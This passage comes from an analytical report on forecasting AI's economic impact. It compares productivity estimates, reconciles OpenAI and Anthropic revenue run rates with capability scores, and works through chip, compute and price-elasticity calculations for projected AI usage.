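Labour productivity is output per hour. It usually rises more than TFP, because firms respond to better technology by investing in equipment, which also raises output per hour. The OECD's first estimates for the United States, in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), were 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity, a ratio of about 1.5. Dividing Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points of labour productivity growth by that ratio gives roughly one point of TFP growth a year.

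| Estimate | Adopted share | TFP growth (points a year) | TFP gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 23% of exposed tasks | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 23% of exposed tasks at first, phased in along a historical curve | 0.15 on average | 1.5% |
| OECD (2024) | 23% or 40% | 0.25–0.6 | 2.5–6.2% |
| OECD (revised, 2025) | Updated adoption paths | 0.3–0.9 | 3.0–9.4% |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Widespread adoption before the decade begins | About 1 (converted) | About 10% |

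Using a common basis corrects some popular comparisons. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts Goldman Sachs' estimate of 1.5% a year with an OECD estimate of barely more than 0.5%, but the first figure is for labour productivity and the second appears to be for TFP. The OECD's 2024 estimates for labour productivity reached 0.9 points, so the difference at the upper end was less than twofold, rather than the apparent threefold.

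The table also shows that the adopted share explains little of the gap between Acemoglu and the OECD's lower estimate, since both use 23%. The OECD's gain per task is about twice Acemoglu's saving. To reach 2.5% in ten years, roughly 36% of output would have to be exposed, against his 20%. (This ignores the links between industries in the OECD's model, which also affect the total.)

The OECD estimates have risen since 2024. *奇跡か伝説か?*, a post on a Japanese economics blog (himaginary, 2025), reproduces the abstract of a later version, which gives the 0.3 to 0.9 points shown in the table. For labour productivity, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* gives 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in countries with high exposure, after the OECD economists updated their adoption paths. The lower end has hardly changed, so most of the revision is to the upper end, which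 assumes fast adoption.

Forecasters disagree about what happens once AI has spread unevenly. In the OECD's model, industries where AI helps little may grow as a share of the economy and hold back average growth, which economists call the Baumol effect. Arnon expects the industries most exposed to AI to grow as a share of the economy instead, leaving annual growth almost 0.04 percentage points higher even after adoption ends. The OECD result depends on how readily consumers switch to products that become cheaper, so a forecaster should vary that assumption too.

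### Korinek's objection

The formula holds exposure and profitability fixed, but better models expand the range of tasks AI can do, and falling prices make more of them worth giving to AI. If exposure, the profitable share and the saving per task all doubled within the decade, Acemoglu's 0.66% would become 5.3%, because the formula multiplies the three together. Arnon allows for some of this growth. He expects the affected share of output to rise from just under 10% to around 15% over two decades, and the average labour saving from 25% to 40% over the coming decades.

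Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, takes the objection much further. According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu divides tasks into easy ones that AI can learn and hard ones that it mostly won't be able to, while Korinek sees a continuous range of difficulty and expects AI to move up it as developers add compute and data. A diagnosis is harder to check than a transcript, but he thinks this affects only when AI will be able to produce one. In his fastest scenarios, economic growth reaches 18% a year.

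AI Frontiers calls this a 25-fold difference, but it divides one year's growth (18%) by Acemoglu's older figure for the gain over ten years (0.71%). Ten years of 18% growth would make an economy more than five times its original size.

No adopted share can reconcile the two. Even if AI could do every task in the economy and firms adopted it for all of them, Acemoglu's formula, with his saving of 14.4% per task, would give a gain of 14.4% over the whole decade. That is less than one year of growth in Korinek's fastest scenario. Growth that fast requires AI either to replace labour almost entirely, so that the economy can add workers by building chips, as in GATE, or to speed up research, and the formula leaves out both. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* similarly argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but omits the most important channels.

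That criticism is fair for forecasts of very advanced AI. For the next few years, Acemoglu's method has the advantage that researchers can measure each factor and repeat the exposure ratings as models improve. AI Frontiers proposes watching wages as well. It would support Acemoglu's view if copywriters' pay fell while nurses' and teachers' pay did not. It would support Korinek's view if pay gaps between occupations narrowed faster than retraining could explain. But wages also respond to many other things, so repeating the ratings would test more directly whether exposure is changing.

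### Costs that fall more slowly than compute

Cheaper compute makes a task worth giving to AI only if compute is a large part of the cost. In the vision study, it was a tiny part. Svanberg and colleagues priced an hour on a cloud chip at $0.34, so the compute to replace a full-time worker would cost about $800 a year, compared with more than $240,000 a year to maintain the system. Compute prices matter more for an AI agent that uses millions of tokens a day, because it costs more to run, but the firm still has to connect the agent to its systems and check its work.

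Suppose a system costs $1 million, of which $200,000 is compute and the rest is engineering, data and checking. The price of compute halves every year, and everything else gets 5% cheaper a year. After five years, the compute costs about $6,000 and the rest $619,000. The price of compute has fallen 97%, but the whole system is only 37% cheaper, a decline of about 9% a year. In simulations by Svanberg and colleagues, more than half of the exposed pay still went to human workers in 2042 when system costs fell 10% a year.

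Errors add a further cost. In the cost model that Svanberg and colleagues used, halving the error rate takes more than 300 times as much data. Li and colleagues conclude that firms will often permanently stop short of full automation, because the last improvements in accuracy cost more than the labour they save. A forecaster who counts each exposed task as either automated or not will miss this partial automation.

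Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the vision team, predicts that firms will first automate the tasks that are already worth automating, and that progress will then slow until new business models or much lower costs make the remaining tasks worthwhile. This reasoning is most convincing for specialised systems that need their own data and engineers. It is weaker where one general model can do many tasks without adaptation, because the model's developer pays once for accuracy that benefits every customer.

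AI might also reduce the costs that fall slowly. AI Frontiers suggests that it could automate compliance work and speed up regulatory approval, which no earlier technology could do, and Svanberg and colleagues expected better developer tools to lower staffing costs. In the example above, if engineering, data and checking became 30% cheaper a year instead of 5%, the system's cost would fall 86% in five years, to about $141,000. A forecaster who expects rapid adoption therefore needs evidence that integration and checking costs are falling as well as token prices.

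## Using revenue to connect capability with use

Few outsiders have the cost data needed to estimate which tasks will be worth giving to AI. Revenue is easier to observe, and it shows which uses customers already consider worth the price. New figures for the largest developers come out every few months, sometimes every few weeks. Revenue also puts a chatbot subscription and a month of work by AI agents on the same scale, unlike counts of users or requests.

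Revenue doesn't measure unpaid use, whether by the public or by AI developers' own staff. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest of its roughly 1.2 billion weekly users therefore added nothing to its subscription revenue.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

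The usual revenue figure is a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. The term has no standard definition. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, companies usually annualise recent revenue but sometimes use recent bookings (signed contracts) instead.

Anthropic gave run rates of $14 billion and $47 billion when it announced funding rounds, and $81 billion in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The other figures for Anthropic come from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* and The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026).

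The OpenAI figures for 2024 and 2025 are from Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026), and the August 2026 figure is from PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). The September figure is from Mills's Axios article *Scoop* (2026), which took it from unnamed sources.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | | $87 million | Investor's compilation |
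| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | OpenAI: company; Anthropic: investor's compilation |
| End of 2025 | about $20 billion | $9 billion | OpenAI: company; Anthropic: investor's compilation |
| February 2026 | | $14 billion | Company |
| April 2026 | | $30 billion | Analyst firm |
| Late May 2026 | | $47 billion | Company |
| End of July 2026 | | over $65 billion | Press report, unconfirmed |
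| August 2026 | over $40 billion | | Press report, unconfirmed |
| Late September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | | Unnamed sources |
| 31 October 2026 | | about $81 billion | SEC filing |

Anthropic's run rates match the revenue it has since disclosed well. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before its public offering. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion in the second. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports $17.0 billion for the third quarter, from an amended filing. Multiplied by four, these figures come to $19 billion, $46 billion and $68 billion, close to the run rates of the same months.

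A run rate is a poor guide to revenue for the whole year when growth is this fast. *The AI Landscape* (AI Central, 2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion, up from $386 million in 2024 but only about half of the $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025. Growth figures can also mislead. InterCapital, citing Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026 alone, but the run rate roughly tripled in that quarter. The 80 is probably an annual rate, since tripling every quarter would multiply revenue by 81 in a year.

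Reports on OpenAI's revenue conflict. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cited an unnamed person who put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. The News International reported that the run rate had risen by more than 70% since the quarter began, so a current run rate of $70 billion implies about $41 billion in early July. Even without growth, a $41 billion run rate would produce slightly more than $10 billion in a quarter, which leaves no room for a rise to $70 billion. The $70 billion may include signed contracts, or one of the reports may be wrong. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) put the run rate near $50 billion. Quarterly revenue is the safer starting point for OpenAI, though it is also unconfirmed.

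Revenue growth also reflects both new customers and heavier use by existing ones. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Its existing customers were therefore spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. An adoption survey would have counted them as adopters in both years and shown no change.

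### Fitting revenue to capability

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, added revenue to its forecasting model in August 2026. The model predicts when developers will reach "Automated Coder", AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The revenue method has four steps:

1. Fit the leading developer's run rate as an exponential function of the ECI. By the project's estimate, revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points.
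2. Guess what the run rate will be when a developer has just reached Automated Coder.
3. Find the ECI at which the fitted curve reaches that revenue.
4. Use the rest of the model, which projects compute and software progress, to estimate when AI will reach that ECI.

The third step is

ECI needed = current ECI + 15 × log₁₀(revenue at Automated Coder ÷ current revenue)

Suppose a forecaster guesses $1 trillion. Given Anthropic's $65 billion in July and the project's figure of 161 for the current ECI, the ECI would have to rise about 18 points, to 179. At the project's estimate of 15 points a year, that would take about 1.2 years.

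The guess in the second step has little evidence behind it, because nobody has seen a company with an Automated Coder. But the calculation uses a logarithm, so if the right figure is three times higher or lower, the answer moves by only about seven points, or half a year.

The slope matters as much, and it depends on the company. A forecaster can use Epoch AI's scores to compare each developer's revenue with its own best model at the time:

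| Developer | Period | Best ECI | Annualised revenue | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to July 2026 | 134.3 to 162.5 | $1 billion to $65 billion | 16 |
| OpenAI | End of 2024 to mid-2026 | 142.7 to 161.7 | $6 billion to $40 billion | 23 |
| Whichever earned more | End of 2024 to July 2026 | 142.7 to 162.5 | $6 billion to $65 billion | 19 |

Anthropic's history fits the project's 15 points well, but OpenAI's does not. With OpenAI's slope, $1 trillion in revenue corresponds to an ECI of about 188 instead of 179. The two companies have similar models but have had very different revenue growth, so much of that growth must come from something other than the capability the ECI measures.

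The AI Futures Project gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers than to revenue, because it is clearer what speedup would count as full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, was struck that revenue, programmers' speed and the length of tasks AI can complete all gave him basically the same date. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three methods feed into the same model of compute and software progress. The modellers also admit that they may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

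### Extending revenue over time

The December 2025 version of the project's model came with a discussion of a simpler method, which is to extend the revenue trend until it rivals world output. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A company with $81 billion in revenue would reach that level in 3.2 years if its revenue grew tenfold each year, or in 6.6 years if it grew threefold.

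This method avoids guessing how much a developer will earn when AI automates coding. But revenue could reach the scale of the world economy long after coding is automated, and the method assumes growth continues whatever caused it. With revenue tied to the ECI, a slowdown in data centre construction lowers the forecast, and faster research by AI raises it.

In Epoch AI's scores, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. If progress fell back to that rate, the 18 points in the example would take three years instead of 1.3. Someone who forecasts by extending the revenue trend would notice the change only after revenue growth had slowed.

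However, the two methods are nearly the same as long as the ECI rises steadily. If revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points and the ECI rises 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold every year.

### From $65 billion to $1 trillion

With a constant growth rate,

years needed = ln(target ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

The target is about 15.4 times Anthropic's run rate in July 2026. The last column of the table shows what the ECI would be on the target date if it rose by 15 points a year.

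| Revenue growth a year | Years to $1 trillion | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.2 | October 2027 | 179 |
| Sevenfold | 1.4 | December 2027 | 182 |
| Fivefold | 1.7 | April 2028 | 186 |
| Threefold | 2.5 | January 2029 | 198 |
| 2.4-fold | 3.1 | September 2029 | 208 |

Slower revenue growth therefore delays the forecast date and also raises the estimate of how capable a model must be to automate coding. If the ECI keeps its pace, each point corresponds to less additional revenue, so revenue reaches $1 trillion at a higher ECI score. But if revenue slows because of a price war, the capability needed to automate coding hasn't changed, so the forecaster should lower the $1 trillion guess instead.

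The AI Futures Project used a median of fivefold to sevenfold growth, although Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. The modellers expected this growth to slow soon. They also wanted to allow for changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that serves customers, which the fitted curve leaves out, and for the possibility that revenue is not an exponential function of the ECI.

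Growth has since slowed even more than they assumed. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, a rate of 2.4-fold a year. Three months is a short period, though, and third-quarter revenue was 47% above the second quarter's, a rate of 4.6-fold a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. But PYMNTS also reports a 2028 revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion, which would require growth of only about 75% a year from the third-quarter level. Even if Anthropic expects to beat that target easily, tenfold growth now looks like a poor default assumption.

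### What else changes revenue

**Margins and the share of compute for customers.** Revenue can grow because a developer buys more compute or because it earns more from each dollar of compute. Anthropic earned $1.70 per dollar of compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS, which implies compute spending of about $40 billion a year. The press reports on its 2025 spending mentioned earlier imply about $0.67 per dollar. Between 2025 and the third quarter, then,

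15-fold revenue ≈ 6-fold compute spending × 2.5-fold revenue per dollar of compute

The last factor has less room to grow than the other. It has two parts:

revenue per dollar of compute = share of compute serving customers × revenue per dollar of that compute

If 40% of Anthropic's compute served customers, as the 2025 reports suggest, each dollar of compute spent on them brought in $4.25 of revenue. If the share had risen to 80%, the same total revenue works out to only about $2.13 per dollar. The share could then rise by at most another quarter, to 100%, and further revenue growth would have to come from more compute or higher margins.

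Growth can also cost more than it brings in. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term compute. PYMNTS gives an 11% profit margin for the same quarter, but that adjusted figure leaves out some costs. OpenAI's reported operating loss of $10.9 billion was larger than its revenue. If investors stopped covering such losses, prices would probably have to rise, and some of today's use would disappear.

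A forecaster who fits a curve to Anthropic's revenue alone counts customers it won from OpenAI as growth in the use of AI. For every dollar Anthropic earned, OpenAI earned nearly $3 in 2025 and about $0.59 in the third quarter of 2026. From the end of 2024 to that quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew about 13-fold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Their combined revenue grew a little over fivefold a year, from roughly $7 billion a year to $108 billion. This combined growth rate is near the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range, and is probably a better guide to how quickly demand has grown.

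Anthropic's slowdown may mean that demand for Claude Code and its other products is nearing saturation, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Mowshowitz instead points to customers' dislike of several recent Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI and possibly a seasonal dip. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the same quarter, so the two companies' combined revenue still grew by about 47%. That combined growth fits Mowshowitz's explanation better, at least for that quarter.

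Adding the companies' revenues together is also a problem because they have historically calculated revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. The developer records $100 if it reports gross revenue and $80 if it reports net revenue. A forecaster can compare growth rates if each company keeps its method, but should be careful with small differences in revenue levels.

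One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that if enough developers stayed close to the frontier, price competition could hold revenue down even as capability rose without limit. Some developers do stay close. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 scored 157 on the ECI in July 2026, a level OpenAI's best model had passed in March. The Tribune reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that customers may switch to cheaper or open models. OpenAI priced its new GPT-6.1 Terra 50% below two of its other models.

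Lower prices also weaken revenue as a measure of use:

revenue = tokens sold × average price per token

If the price per token halves and revenue doubles, customers are using four times as many tokens. If revenue stays flat after the price cut, use has still doubled. Forecasters therefore need price data over time before treating flat revenue as evidence of saturation.

**Demand financed by suppliers.** Another reader of the blog distrusted revenue because suppliers finance part of the demand for AI. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute and resell its models, as AI Central notes, and Anthropic has promised them at least $224.5 billion over the coming years. This arrangement mostly inflates the suppliers' revenue, because Anthropic can spend their investment on their chips and cloud services. It inflates Anthropic's revenue only if the suppliers, or companies they fund, buy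 more of its models than they otherwise would. The objection therefore applies more to forecasts based on cloud or chip sales than to those based on developers' revenue. Revenue from pilot projects is a separate concern, because companies may stop paying when the project ends.

### Why estimates of AI spending differ fortyfold

Some forecasts need spending across the whole economy rather than one developer's revenue. Estimates for 2025 run from $37 billion to almost $1.5 trillion. Dubach compared figures from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures and the market research firms IDC and Gartner with a sum of the revenue that sellers disclosed. By his account, they count the following:

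| Estimate | Amount for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | Generative AI bought by US companies, from a survey of 495 decision-makers |
| Sum of sellers' run rates | $100–135 billion | AI revenue of developers, cloud providers and software companies worldwide |
| IDC | $307 billion | Software, services and hardware in AI products for organisations, including older kinds of AI |
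| Gartner | $1,478 billion | All of these plus chips, servers, and phones and PCs with AI features |

Phones and PCs make up $389 billion, or about 26%, of Gartner's AI spending total. Generative AI models make up $14 billion, less than 1%. Somebody who replaces a broken phone adds the full price of the new one to the total, even if they never use its AI features.

The figures also cover different periods. Menlo Ventures estimated spending over the year, while the sellers' figures are run rates from the end of 2025 and early 2026. Menlo's $37 billion is more than the combined run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025, which were about $29 billion by Dubach's figures, but less than the early 2026 run rates, which total $44 billion. Dubach writes that the $37 billion would not cover the end-of-2025 run rates, which contradicts his figures.

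Adding up sellers' revenue can count the same money several times. Suppose a bank pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. The provider passes $80 to the model's developer, who spends $60 renting computers, and the computers' owner spends $40 on chips. The four sellers report $280 in total, but the bank has bought only $100 of AI. Dubach's sum falls from about $386 billion to $131 billion once he removes chips. He also removes about $11 billion of OpenAI sales already in Microsoft's figures and $7 billion of Anthropic sales already in Amazon's. After further adjustments, he arrives at about $123 billion. Counting only company filings and dollar figures from earnings calls leaves $63 billion to $73 billion.

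A forecaster relating capability to use should measure use by developers' revenue, because the other estimates of AI spending include much that doesn't depend on how good the models are. For estimating AI's effect on economic output, spending by final customers is more suitable. Chips and servers should be left out of that total, since customers' payments already cover them. As with adoption surveys, the growth rate has to come from the same series as the level, because the series grow at very different rates. Gartner's forecast of $2.5 trillion in AI spending for 2026 implies growth of about 70%, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing more than fivefold a year.

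## Checking forecast usage against prices and available compute

Chips have to produce every token customers buy, so forecasters can use the predicted number of requests to work out how many chips and how much electricity would be needed. The forecast also has to assume a price at which customers would want that many requests.

### From requests to chips

The accounting identity from the first section gives the inference compute for a day. Dividing by the seconds in a day and by the useful speed of a chip gives the number of chips:

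chips = requests a day × tokens per request × FLOP per token ÷ (86,400 × useful FLOP per second per chip)

Suppose an AI service receives 3 billion requests a day. That is slightly more than ChatGPT's consumer traffic in July 2025, when users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day. Each request takes 1,000 tokens, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP (a model with about 100 billion active parameters), and each chip delivers 2 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Then

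1. 3 × 10⁹ requests × 1,000 tokens = 3 × 10¹² tokens a day
2. 3 × 10¹² tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP = 6 × 10²³ FLOP a day
3. 6 × 10²³ ÷ 86,400 = about 6.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second
4. 6.9 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 2 × 10¹⁴ = about 35,000 chips

If the average request grows to 10,000 tokens, the service needs about 350,000 chips without a single new user.

The useful speed is the least certain of these inputs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the example assumes that a chip achieves about a tenth of its rated speed. If chips actually achieved a fifth, half as many would be enough.

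A large data centre gives a rough conversion from chips to electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and an electrical capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 55 megawatts and 350,000 need about 550 megawatts.

### Peaks, memory and input tokens

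The example spreads requests evenly over the day, but people send more during working hours. If the busiest hour brings twice the average traffic, the service needs 70,000 chips for that hour, and half of them are spare on average. Chip forecasts should therefore be based on peak traffic, although average traffic is mostly enough for forecasting electricity use. A company can use the spare chips for training during quiet hours, or offer a discount for requests that can wait.

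Memory is one reason chips fall so far short of their ratings. To generate one token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. Suppose they take up 100 gigabytes and the chip can read 3,000 gigabytes a second. It can then read them 30 times a second, so a single user gets at most 30 tokens a second. That takes only 6 × 10¹² FLOP a second, or 3% of the useful speed in the example. To reach the full 2 × 10¹⁴, the chip has to generate tokens for about 33 users at once, using each read of the parameters for all of them. Long conversations make this harder, because the chip also has to store each user's text in memory.

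Chip designers have been easing this limit. The Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2026, rates hardware by its memory and the links between chips as well as its FLOP. The growth rates given earlier for agentic inference capacity and compute, from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, imply that each unit of compute can serve nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Forecasters who assume that the useful speed of newer chips is still a tenth of their rated speed may therefore overestimate how many chips the world needs.

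Input tokens can matter even more. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that models on OpenRouter processed about 13 input tokens for every output token from January to April 2025. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately programming and role-play apps, so other services will have different ratios. If the 1,000 tokens in the example are only the answer and each request also has 13,000 input tokens, the total is 14,000 tokens, and the service needs about 490,000 chips instead of 35,000.

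The service might need far fewer chips, because providers can store and reuse input they have already processed, for example when an agent sends the same long document with every step. If the service reuses 90% of its input, it processes only 1,300 new input tokens per request and needs only about 80,000 chips. Prices reflect this reduced processing. According to list prices that *TSFLab* (2026) collected in October, OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens of new input for GPT-6 Sol, $0.20 per million of stored input and $10 per million of output.

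### How much of a company's compute serves customers

The next step is to compare the chips a forecast needs with the chips available for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's data centres at 1.9 GW in 2025. If 31% of that power went to inference, the same share as in its 2024 compute spending, OpenAI had roughly 0.6 GW for its users. The example with short requests would use about a tenth of this. Requests ten times as long would use nearly all of it, leaving little for peaks in demand. OpenAI could not have served that traffic in 2025 without a smaller model, more efficient chips or less compute for research.

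Outsiders usually infer the share for serving customers from the gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service:

inference spending = revenue × (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI used this for the 2025 estimate of Anthropic's inference spending in the first section, starting from a reported gross margin of 40%.

That margin cannot still hold. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent nearly $10 billion on all its compute and infrastructure. The table shows what different margins would imply, assuming inference is the only direct cost.

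| Gross margin | Inference spending in the quarter | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $10.2 billion | More than 100% |
| 60% | $6.8 billion | About 68% |
| 80% | $3.4 billion | About 34% |

Anthropic was also training models, so its margin must have been well above 40%. But plausible margins are consistent with inference taking anywhere from a third to two thirds of its compute. The best published figures for inference's share are therefore still 31% for OpenAI in 2024 and 40% for Anthropic in 2025, and both are out of date. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so an error of ten percentage points in its inference share would amount to about $5 billion.

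The method can also miss free users. If a company records the cost of serving them as marketing, its gross margin looks high and its inference spending looks low. This could matter a great deal for OpenAI, since more than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay.

The split of compute between research and customers will also keep changing. GATE's planner chooses it decades ahead, but a real company may have to move chips from research to customers within weeks if a product becomes popular. Forecasters should therefore check whether the projected usage fits within the compute available to customers under at least two shares, such as 35% and 65%.

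A forecast of AI use across the economy needs to be compared with the world's total AI compute, because the leading developers use less than half of it. Epoch AI estimates that this total tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Applying OpenAI's growth rate to the world would overstate how much AI everyone else can run.

### How usage responds to price

A usage forecast also implies an amount of spending. At GPT-6 Sol's output price, the 3 trillion tokens a day in the example would cost customers about $11 billion a year. At the price of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model at $0.50 per million output tokens, they would cost about $550 million a year. Customers might be willing to spend $550 million but not $11 billion.

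Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. If it stays constant,

usage multiplier = (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

spending multiplier = usage multiplier × new price ÷ old price

Above an elasticity of 1, a price cut raises total spending. Below 1, spending falls even though people use more. The effect on chips also depends on why the price fell. If developers found a way to use fewer FLOP per token, extra usage needs less compute than it would if they had merely accepted lower profits. For a tenfold price fall:

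| Elasticity | Usage | Spending | Compute, if FLOP per token stays the same | Compute, if FLOP per token falls threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 6.3 | × 0.63 | × 6.3 | × 2.1 |
| 1.2 | × 15.8 | × 1.6 | × 15.8 | × 5.3 |

The last column is probably closer to recent experience. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) attributes about a threefold yearly fall in cost to better algorithms, and the rest of the fall to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

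There is little evidence about the elasticity itself. Fradkin gives no estimate and calls the response to price an open question. The study's revenue figures don't measure it either, because they value all tokens at April 2025 prices. Between January and April 2025, OpenRouter's traffic rose from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day, while its revenue rose from about $85,000 to over $200,000. Revenue per token roughly halved while usage grew fivefold because customers shifted towards cheaper models and OpenRouter itself was growing. Treating these changes as a response to price cuts would wrongly give an elasticity of about 2.

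In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared companies that serve the same open model at different prices, so differences in model quality can't explain why one company gets more traffic. They estimated price elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

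Even a precise estimate of this kind would overstate how sensitive the market as a whole is to price. A company that cuts its price alone attracts customers who were already buying the same model elsewhere, but when every company cuts its price, total sales can grow only if people use more AI. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller, so lower prices should not raise total spending in the short run.

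Two other findings suggest that price matters less than quality for many customers. Open models cost nearly 90% less than closed models with similar test scores but handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that overall demand responds little to price, although some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose.

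The long-run elasticity could well exceed 1, because a firm that ignores a price cut this month may redesign a product around cheaper AI next year. Demirer and colleagues don't rule this out. An elasticity of about 0.8 is a reasonable starting point for a one-year forecast, but forecasts for later years should show results for both 0.8 and 1.2. The rise in total AI spending doesn't show whether the elasticity exceeds 1, since better models and new users would have raised spending even at constant prices.

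### Price per token and price per task

An elasticity is useful only when applied to the right price. If a new model costs half as much per token but generates five times as many tokens before it answers, the price per completed task rises to 2.5 times its previous level. A customer deciding whether to hand over a task cares about the price per task.

Studies of AI prices differ widely because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on a benchmark. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The yearly rate of decline ranges from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score chosen.

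Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of reaching a given test score by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. This cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The decline was slower than in most of Epoch AI's price-per-token estimates, partly because newer models generate more tokens. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

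Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers made them larger and had them reason for longer. Both trends affect use, since a firm that always wants the strongest model pays more per task each year even as simpler work, such as summarizing, gets cheaper.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from over 21,000 list prices, adjusted for each model's estimated capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year. The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year, and the average price of models on sale rose. Nearly all of the fall in the adjusted price came from new models that could do more for a similar price.

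That 40% fall is much slower than the other studies found. Zhu's index weights every listing equally, including expensive ones, whereas the other studies track the lowest price for reaching a given score. The estimate's 95% interval is also wide, from 10% to 59%. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Assuming that prices will keep falling tenfold a year into 2027 therefore needs more justification than it did a year ago.

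The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also included a result for the price per completed task, which the November revision withdrew. The token counts came from one measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month, so Zhu could not tell from the data whether the price of a task had risen or fallen. Zhu cites a separate Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but the new data cover too few of the same models to test that estimate.

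A forecast should use the price per task to estimate how many tasks customers hand over, and the tokens per task to estimate how many chips those tasks need. Using a single token price for both steps would miss any change in how much models write. Applying the largest price falls to the whole market would be a worse error. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly flat in 2025 because they moved to better models.

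### When usage measures supply

So far, the calculations have assumed that customers can buy as much as they want at the current price. When they can't,

observed usage = the smaller of demand and capacity

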